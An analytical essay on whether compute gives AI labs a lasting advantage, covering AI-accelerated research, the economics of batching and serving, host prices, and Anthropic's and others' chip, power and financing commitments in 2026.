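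A sharper test would count only research compute, measure it before the results appear, and use labs that did not pay for their chips by selling models. Meta and SpaceXAI come close to meeting the last condition, since Meta's advertising business and SpaceX's investors provide money whether or not a model succeeds. Neither lab was among the leaders in 2026, and SpaceXAI now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic. Meta turned decisively towards frontier models only in late 2025, so it is early to judge, but both cases count against the strong claim that the lab with the most compute wins. They don't show that compute is unimportant, because the scaling law predicts differences of only a few per cent between the five labs, and a good or bad choice of method would hide them.

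### When AI does part of the research

The scaling law treats compute as an input to training one model. The strongest argument that compute will matter more is that labs can now also use it to do research. A lab with more chips can run more AI agents and more experiments, so it finds better methods sooner, uses them to build better agents, and repeats the process.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, scores were rising 1.9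 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. The researchers said they could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is mixed evidence for a compute moat, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, but the AI systems that helped its researchers also run on chips.

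The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the reading that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue for that reading. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

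In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, though OpenAI's compute had also grown.

In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The heaviest users had agent bills of $23,000 a day, or almost $6 million over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but few smaller labs could afford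 to spend this much on agents for their researchers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose growth in training compute and better software each used to contribute half of progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

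Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally, its speed is proportional to the square root of their product (a Cobb-Douglas function), so tripling the speed with the same experiment compute takes nine times the labour. Assuming that some of the speed-up has other causes, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, which is roughly consistent with Cotra's figure, although people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

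The same formula explains how a lead in compute could compound. Suppose one lab has 46% more compute than another and equally good human researchers. While people do all the research, the extra compute speeds up software progress by a factor of √1.46, or 1.21. If agents did all of it, compute would supply both the labour and the experiments, and the factor would be 1.46. In a year when the smaller lab's software became ten times as efficient, the larger lab's would become 29 times as efficient (10^1.46). An advantage that began as a 1.9% difference in error would grow every month until ideas became so hard to find that the extra research produced little further gain.

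AI research is not yet fully automated. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. They forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All these estimates assume that a recent and uncertain acceleration will continue, but if they are roughly right, a lead in compute could be worth far more in 2027 than in 2025.

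### Experiments, diffusion and physical limits

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that labour can substitute fairly well for experiments, and much of the disagreement over the loop is about that assumption. Suppose instead that researchers spend half of each project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments they cannot shorten. Thinking and coding nine times as fast would then speed up the project by a factor of only 1.8, and even infinitely fast researchers could not do better than 2. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, accepts that AI is speeding up research dramatically but similarly notes that every experiment draws on the same limited compute. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says that compute may become more of a constraint as other obstacles disappear.

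An episode in August suggests that chips were already scarce inside OpenAI. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of the decline by moving chips to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other uses for them. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

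If experiments are the constraint, the loop runs more slowly, which weakens the forecast of runaway progress. But compute becomes a more important source of advantage, because every lab can hire or rent clever agents, while a lab with more chips can test more of the agents' ideas.

Diffusion is a more serious problem for that claim. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, four months behind, and progress speeds up as models improve. The follower speeds up too, four months later, so the delay stays at four months. The capability gap widens, because four months at twice the old pace brings as much progress as eight months did before, and four months at four times the pace brings as much as sixteen. The delay grows only if the leader has something the follower can't obtain, such as a larger share of the world's chips or methods that stay secret, and it shrinks if the follower can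 copy the leader.

Labs seem to believe that others could copy their methods. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which would be pointless if only Anthropic could use it. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, think China could probably steal the training recipe for the advanced system they foresee, and perhaps the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported faster research in the same year, so using AI to speed up research does not by itself give either an edge over the other.

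The physical supply of chips sets a later limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration that starts from 20%, their combined share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total capacity. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Well before the two labs reach that limit, one could expand quickly only by outbidding the other for the same chips.

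## Measuring scale economies in serving

Compute can also give a lab an advantage after training, if serving more users makes each answer cheaper. A lab with more users could then undercut its rivals, or charge the same price and earn a higher margin. The earlier example of a $1 billion model assumed that every million tokens cost $1 to serve, however many the lab sold. In practice that cost falls as traffic grows. Whether this gives larger labs a durable advantage depends on how much traffic a firm needs before the cost stops falling.

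### Why users are cheaper together

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights (its trained parameters) from memory and calculate with them. The weights are the same for every user, so chips that produce the next token for a batch of 100 users read the weights once instead of 100 times. The chips must still read each user's stored context (the results of earlier calculations on that user's conversation).

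Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a set of study cards for a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, puts this into equations. One step gives each of the B users in a batch one more token:

Step time = the larger of computing time and memory time

Computing time = B × calculations per token ÷ chip speed

Memory time = (weights + B × context per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

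Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can read from memory. The step takes the larger of the two times because the chips can calculate with one part of the model while reading the next. The cost per token is the hardware's price per second times the step time, divided by B.

In a small batch, reading the weights takes most of the time, so doubling the number of users nearly halves the cost per token. Once the batch is large enough that computing takes longer than reading the weights, each extra user lengthens the step in proportion, and the cost per token stops falling.

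Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has the numbers for a real case: Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so reading them takes 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Over the 1,000 steps, memory time comes to 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 for each user. Computing time comes to 1.5 milliseconds for each user, most of it spent processing the prompt. The two are equal at 869 users. (Epoch AI also gives a lower figure for computing time, which would move the crossover to about 1,090.)

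The table converts these times into costs, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, or 6 cents a second for the rack. Real chips fall short of their rated speeds, so the last two columns apply corrections that Epoch AI obtained by fitting its model to 111 benchmark runs. In those runs, the chips reached 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and delays added 5 milliseconds to each step.

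| Users in the batch | Cost per million output tokens at rated speeds | Corrected cost | Corrected tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.55 | $4.84 | 124 |
| 870 | $0.09 | $0.64 | 107 |
| 4,500 | $0.09 | $0.21 | 65 |

At rated speeds the cost curve is flat from about 870 users. With the corrections it keeps falling steeply until about 4,500 users, then slowly approaches a floor of $0.14. No host can reach the floor, because each user's text arrives more slowly as the batch grows. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, which limits the batch to about 10,000 users and makes $0.17 the lowest achievable cost.

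The corrected costs may still be too low. In a SemiAnalysis benchmark, the same rack costs $0.06 per million tokens, counting input and output together, when each user gets 64 tokens a second. Counted the same way, the table's $0.21 would be only about $0.02, though the benchmark may have used different requests. At 103 tokens a second, which is 60% faster, the benchmark cost rises more than fivefold to $0.33. Labs pass some of this cost on to customers. According to the blogger mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference*, Anthropic charges three times the normal price for a version of Claude that runs about 2.5 times as fast.

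Anyone who can run a model can estimate how its unit cost falls with scale by measuring that cost at two numbers of simultaneous requests. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) served medical models on Nvidia's A800 chips. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that their unit cost fell 2.6-fold as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. If each step takes a fixed time plus an equal amount for each request, the fixed time equals the time that about 23 requests add. On that assumption, the unit cost at 48 requests was within about 50% of its floor.

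### Sparse models need bigger batches

Kimi K2.6, like DeepSeek's models, is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 8 of its 256 experts for each token. Different users' tokens need different experts, so batching a few users together saves little. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the share of the experts that the chips must read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᴮ, where B is the number of users in the batch and s is the total number of experts divided by the number active, which is 32 for R1. That share is 3% for one user, 40% for 16 users and 96% for 100. Sixteen users together therefore need almost 13 times as much expert data as one user. Reading the experts becomes a fixed cost only when the batch reaches a hundred or so.

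Erdil's full model also includes the time chips spend exchanging results. Splitting a language model over more chips shortens the calculations in each step, but the chips must communicate several times in every layer, and each exchange takes several microseconds, so beyond a certain number, extra chips make the language model slower.

The best set-up also depends on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil found that market prices in 2024 were consistent with the value of a token rising with roughly the third or fourth power of speed. On that assumption, DeepSeek-V3 is served most efficiently on 54 H100 chips with a batch of 247 users, who each get 116 tokens a second. This costs $1.10 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. For Llama 3 70B, a smaller model that is not a mixture of experts, the most efficient set-up is 7 chips and 136 users. Using a simpler version of the economic model,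 Erdil found that hosts of two Llama models charged less than twice the rental cost of the chips.

Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, find a much larger cost disadvantage for small hosts. They calculate that DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million output tokens on a single server with eight H100s, which can serve 16 users at a comfortable speed, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips. The small server costs about $350,000, while the clusters they compare cost $4 million to $13 million.

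That 80-fold gap overstates the advantage of size. Yuan and Long recommend a rival product from the chip company Skymizer, whose chief executive they thank for help, and a high cost for the small server strengthens their case. Their figure for the cluster comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a test of open-source serving software on rented chips. LMSYS measured the output of 72 chips while assuming that other chips supplied all the processed prompts they could use, so the $0.26 leaves out the cost of reading prompts. LMSYS also ran the model on groups of 16 chips, and the 72-chip group produced 5.2 times as much per chip. Going from 16 chips to 72 therefore saves about 80%, and most of the rest of the gap comes from running a very large model for only 16 users.

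### The minimum efficient scale

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which average cost stops falling noticeably. Erdil's set-up for DeepSeek-V3 gives a starting point for estimating it. One copy of the model occupies 54 chips, which cost $108 an hour, or about $950,000 a year. It produces 247 × 116 tokens a second, or about 2.5 billion a day.

A copy of the model runs at full capacity only at busy times. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to hosted open-weight models, mostly from users in China, and found that traffic was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m. If average traffic is two-thirds of the peak, a host that pays for its chips all day spends 50% more per token than it would at full capacity, or $1.65 per million tokens. A careful host also wants two copies in each region, so that a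 breakdown does not cut off its customers, and it may need three regions to keep delays short. That makes six copies, or 324 chips, costing $5.7 million a year and serving about 10 billion tokens a day.

This is tiny by industry standards. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was almost 3,000 times as large. A host can also rent the chips if it can find them, so little of the spending is sunk. Beyond this scale, a host handles more traffic by running more copies of the model, and each copy is no more fully used than before.

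As models get larger, the number of chips in an efficient set-up rises more than the number of users. Erdil's efficient set-up for GPT-4, based on a leaked description of the model's design, has 100 chips and 213 users. Efficiently serving a model several times larger might cost a lab tens of millions of dollars a year, still far less than the model cost to train.

The minimum applies to each model separately, because requests to different models cannot share a batch. In the sample studied by Li and colleagues, the five most popular model families received 87% of the requests, and some widely offered models had little traffic. A host that lists thirty models may fill its batches for only a few of them. A lab that sends all its customers to two or three models avoids this problem.

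Coding agents, the fastest-growing use of AI, work with much longer contexts, which reduces the savings from batching more users together. With prompts of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the crossover in Epoch AI's example falls from 869 users to 130. Models that store context less compactly lose even more of the benefit. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, with 100,000 tokens of context, the chips spend longer reading users' contexts than reading the weights once a batch exceeds seven users. Reading the context alone costs about $6 per million tokens, whatever the size of the batch.

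### DeepSeek's own figures

In March 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of what it cost to serve its V3 and R1 models for 24 hours at the end of February. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reports that the models used 278 servers at peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day would have cost $87,072.

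Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the traffic as 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, its revenue would have been $562,027 and its profit 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue.

DeepSeek called this margin theoretical, and its actual revenue was much lower. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) attributes the gap to V3 being cheaper than R1, the website and app being free, and DeepSeek offering discounts at night. The cost figure also leaves out staff, research and training. Even so, DeepSeek needed to collect only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips.

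The account also gives a way to check the minimum efficient scale. On average, a server processed 73,700 input tokens a second or wrote 14,800 output tokens a second. Dividing the day's traffic by these rates gives about 95 servers for reading prompts and 131 for writing. According to Yuan and Long, DeepSeek spread each copy of the model used for writing over 144 chips, or 18 servers, so it was running about seven such copies. Although DeepSeek had become famous around the world a month earlier, a host with about a seventh of its traffic could have filled one copy of the same design.

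DeepSeek's 131 writing servers cost about $50,000 for the day, or $0.30 per million output tokens, close to the $0.20 that LMSYS reported for its imitation of the system. Both are far below Erdil's $1.10. DeepSeek's cost was lower partly because it gave each user only 20 to 22 tokens a second, compared with 116 in Erdil's set-up.

### What hosts charge for the same model

If very large hosts had much lower costs, small ones would struggle to match their prices for the same open-weight model. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 hosts of this OpenAI model on the same benchmark tasks. The table shows eight of them.

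| Host | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Requests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 86.0 | 31.6% |
| Novita | $0.12 | 7.0 | 1.0% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| Google | $0.21 | 6.3 | 0.0% |
| Microsoft | $0.35 | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| Amazon | $0.35 | 11.2 | 3.4% |
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 0.7% |

The five cheapest hosts, including Parasail at $0.17, were all much smaller companies than Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The very lowest prices went with poor service, and DeepInfra failed almost a third of requests. But Crusoe charged about a third of what Amazon and Microsoft did, failed no requests and was more than twice as fast as Amazon. Its version of the model also matched the reference version's accuracy, while Google's reached only 78% of that accuracy. Cerebras, which makes its own chips for fast serving, was the fastest and the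 most expensive.

This model is fairly small, which makes it easy to serve efficiently. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which SemiAnalysis lists at 1.6 trillion parameters, is a harder test. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* found that DeepSeek charged the least, at $1.77 per task, and took 19 minutes. Nebius charged $1.85 and Novita $1.86, and they took only two or three minutes longer. Baseten finished in 13 minutes but charged $4.95. Artificial Analysis lists the price from Kimi K3's developer as $2.37 per task, while four other hosts charged between $1.81 and $1.94.

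These prices are better evidence of small hosts' costs than of large hosts' costs. Amazon may have lower costs than Crusoe but still charge more because companies like to buy from a supplier they already use. Some small hosts may be selling below cost to win customers. Still, an investor who claims that scale in serving is a moat has to explain how a firm as small as Novita can sell a 1.6-trillion-parameter model at a price within about 5% of its developer's.

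Hosts may differ more in quality than in price. In the last quarter of 2025, Li and colleagues found that most hosts listed popular models at within 5% of the developer's price, while speeds varied widely. Some hosts with more than a million requests gave slow responses less than 0.3% of the time, but some with less traffic did so close to 5% of the time. This may mean that scale makes a service more reliable. The evidence is weak because Li and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that routes requests between hosts, did not publish the threshold for a slow response.

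### Savings that rivals can copy and savings they can't

Other hosts quickly reproduced the largest savings in DeepSeek's system. DeepSeek described the system on 1 March 2025, and on 5 May LMSYS published open-source software that, on 96 rented chips, came within about 7% of DeepSeek's performance figures. By June the same project was getting 2.7 times as much output per chip on Nvidia's newer racks, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). Another open-source project, vLLM, reached 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip. Anyone who rents the hardware can use this software, so neither large batches nor efficient code gives a lab a lasting edge.

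Idle time is different, because labs can use spare chips for other work. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night. Keeping all 278 servers available to users around the clock would have raised its serving bill by 23%. The blogger mlechner calls this flexibility "the structural moat that model labs enjoy" and ranks firms by how easily they can fill quiet hours. Labs come first, followed by large hosts such as Together AI and Amazon, which can sell discounted overnight processing and serve dozens of models whose demand may peak at different times. Companies that run one model for their own staff come last.

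DeepSeek's saving is at most 18% of the bill for all 278 servers, and it reaches 18% only if the research done at night is worth the full rent of the chips. A host with customers on several continents has smaller peaks. Labs can also reduce their peaks by rationing, as Anthropic has done by cutting users' quotas at busy times.

Caching saves more. When a new request repeats text a host has already processed, the host can reuse the stored results. DeepSeek did this for 56% of its input tokens. If the reused tokens took no computing time, DeepSeek would have needed about 123 more servers without the cache, and its bill would have been 54% higher. Any host can build a cache, but it can reuse only what its own customers have sent. A lab that also makes the chat app or coding agent can arrange prompts so more of the text repeats, which a host selling only access to a model can't do. Caching also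 gives customers a reason to stay with one host, because switching in the middle of a long task means paying to process the whole context again.

Custom chips are harder to assess. Yuan and Long note that Google's latest TPU, which Google designs itself, has much the same balance of computing speed and memory as Nvidia's chips. They see its advantages in the network that links thousands of TPUs, the work it does per watt, and Google's ability to get the chips at cost instead of paying a supplier's price. Getting them at cost could be a real saving for Google, but Google also rents TPUs to Anthropic, so the chips give Google less of an advantage over Anthropic than they give both labs over firms that can only get Nvidia's.

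Labs can also design a model around a particular chip. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that the resulting model runs poorly on TPUs. OpenAI's models activate a smaller share of their parameters than Anthropic's, and Patel says this draws the two labs towards different hardware. When a lab publishes a model's weights, every host with the right chips benefits from the design, which helps to explain why the developers of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 had little or no price advantage.

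A closed lab keeps the saving for itself and the cloud companies that serve its models. Outsiders usually don't know how large those models are, and no independent host can run them, so outsiders can't compare the lab's costs with anyone else's. An analyst who wants to show that OpenAI or Anthropic has such a saving has to look in the company's accounts for a cost of serving that falls faster than it does for hosts of open-weight models.

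## Checking who can secure chips, power and money

A lab that uses its chips efficiently can still fall behind if it cannot get enough of them. Compute gives a firm an advantage only if rivals cannot buy the same capacity at the same price. An evaluator can test this by comparing what the firm pays for a chip-hour with what a rival would pay today. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour under an old contract, and the market price has since risen to $2.60. The lab saves 60 cents on each of 876 million chip-hours a year, or about $530 million, until the contract ends or the price falls back.

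### Demand and supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran a model like Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the computing power in AI chips at the end of 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the requests. Epoch AI also estimated that software engineers who use AI daily would consume 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. It expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the best available measures of demand have been growing about tenfold a year. If those rates continue, demand will catch up with supply after ln(S/D) ÷ ln(10/3.4) years, where S is supply and D is demand today.

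| Input tokens per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Catch-up time if demand is 200 million | Catch-up time if demand is 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 (typical of coding agents) | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4 to 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already short |

These dates are very rough. The supply figure leaves out 60% of the world's AI computing power, but it assumes that no chips are used for training. The tenfold growth includes tokens from small, cheap models, and some of the demand could shift to smaller models as models improve.

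Prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the rent on an existing chip would normally fall by about 23% a year, but the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause, since both were adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. Hyperscalers were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. With chips 30% more cost-effective, that buys about 2.2 times as much new computing power each year. The two labs were on track for about four times as much compute in 2026, so they had to take some of it from other buyers.

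### Chips, memory, power and credit

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the leading ones for all three. A lab that switches from Nvidia to Google's TPUs therefore still depends on TSMC's capacity, though its place in the queue changes. Similarly, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. A shortage of this memory hurts coding agents most because they use long contexts. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 54% more of it than the GB200 rack, but reads it no faster.

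Chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were working, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Even the largest buyers can face late delivery. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

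Credit is the input whose price differs most visibly between firms. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. After five years at 9%, Anthropic would owe $1.54 billion for each $1 billion borrowed. A hyperscaler that could borrow at 5% would owe $1.28 billion, so Anthropic would pay about a fifth more for the same chips.

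Some lenders are also suppliers, and they attach conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an Amazon credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic now also has money from its November share sale, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Smaller labs cannot raise money on that scale, so credit separates the leaders from other labs more than any of the other three inputs.

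### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that share sale, on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Journalists reported different totals for its compute commitments from the first version. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted up to $750 billion, including chip leases. The first amendment gave a single total of $895.4 billion, which the second raised to $900.9 billion. An analyst comparing two labs' commitments should therefore check whether both totals include leases, options and contracts that have not yet started.

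Four suppliers account for about $397 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | pays the shortfall if it spends less |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
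| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |

Much of the rest is for Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the sites and power and run data centres dedicated to Anthropic. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or 24%, of the full $895.4 billion depends on conditions or can be ended by a party. The conditions include suppliers finding finance, sites and regulatory approval, so Anthropic may never get some of the capacity it has announced.

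Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total in the 12 months from the end of September, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. It had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September. With the $81.3 billion from the share sale, that is more than three times what it owes in the first year, but only about half of what it owes by the end of 2030, so the rest must come from customers.

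The amended filing also contains the best evidence that early buyers pay less. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half its compute and infrastructure bill. It did not give the difference in price. If short-term compute cost 30% more, the same capacity on multi-year terms would have cost about $3.85 billion, saving $1.15 billion in one quarter. If it cost 13% more, the saving would have been about equal to the quarter's $567 million operating loss.

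OpenAI claims a lead that Anthropic cannot match by renting. Anthropic was able to rent compute, and forecasters expect the two companies to have similar capacity by the end of 2026, but Anthropic paid more to catch up. The extra cost may not last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open.

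OpenAI's promises are larger but harder to interpret. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so most of the total lay well in the future. Altman did not separate what OpenAI was bound to pay from what it hoped to buy. Like Anthropic, OpenAI rents compute from competitors, including Google and Amazon.

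### Renting Colossus from a competitor

In May 2026 SpaceX, whose AI division SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what SpaceX had at the two sites at the end of 2025.

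Anthropic's rent was probably high. At $2.60 an hour per H100-equivalent, $15 billion a year would rent about 660,000 of them, so Anthropic paid a higher rate unless its part of Colossus 2 supplied another 360,000. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

The two companies have since extended the deal. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that SpaceX should deliver all of the capacity in December 2026, when the fee reaches about $3.1 billion a month. That is almost as much as Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which averaged $3.3 billion a month.

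SpaceX also rents chips to others. Google pays it $920 million a month and can cancel on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Reflection AI, a much smaller American lab, pays $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). It is hard to call SpaceX's chips a moat for its own models when three rivals can rent them. SpaceX evidently expected to earn more, at least for now, by renting out some of its chips than by using them all itself. Google was renting even though it owns more AI chips than anyone else, which suggests that it too was short of capacity.

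The notice period makes this capacity a weak basis for Anthropic's own advantage too. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under the amended terms, either side can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other, so SpaceX could take back all of the capacity by the end of May. The hyperscalers can't leave their contracts so easily, but Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own computing needs first and learn from its orders how its business works.

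### When a contract becomes a liability

Whether a long contract helps or hurts a lab depends on how prices change after it signs. In the table, a lab rents 100,000 H100s for four years at a fixed $2 an hour each, for a total of $7.0 billion. A rival rents the same number at the market price, which starts at $2 and changes once a year.

| Market price | Rival pays | Effect on the lab with the contract |
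|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% every year | $10.8 billion | saves $3.8 billion |
| Rises 30% once, then falls 23% a year | $7.1 billion | saves $0.1 billion |
| Falls 23% every year | $4.9 billion | overpays by $2.1 billion |

In the middle case, a shortage like that of 2026 is followed by a return to normal, and the lab has almost no advantage. Over longer periods, improvements in chips have the largest effect. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, a rival that buys four years later pays 1/1.3⁴, or 35%, as much for the same compute. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI uses in its analysis of training costs, the rival pays 20%. A lab that buys early must therefore earn its return before the rival buys.

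Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon are amounts of money, so if cloud prices fall it may get more compute for the same payment. A five-year lease on particular chips does not give it that protection.

The other risk is weak demand. A lab that must pay for 100,000 chips but needs only half of them in effect pays $4 an hour for each one it uses. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, barely 1% of what the company has since promised its suppliers.

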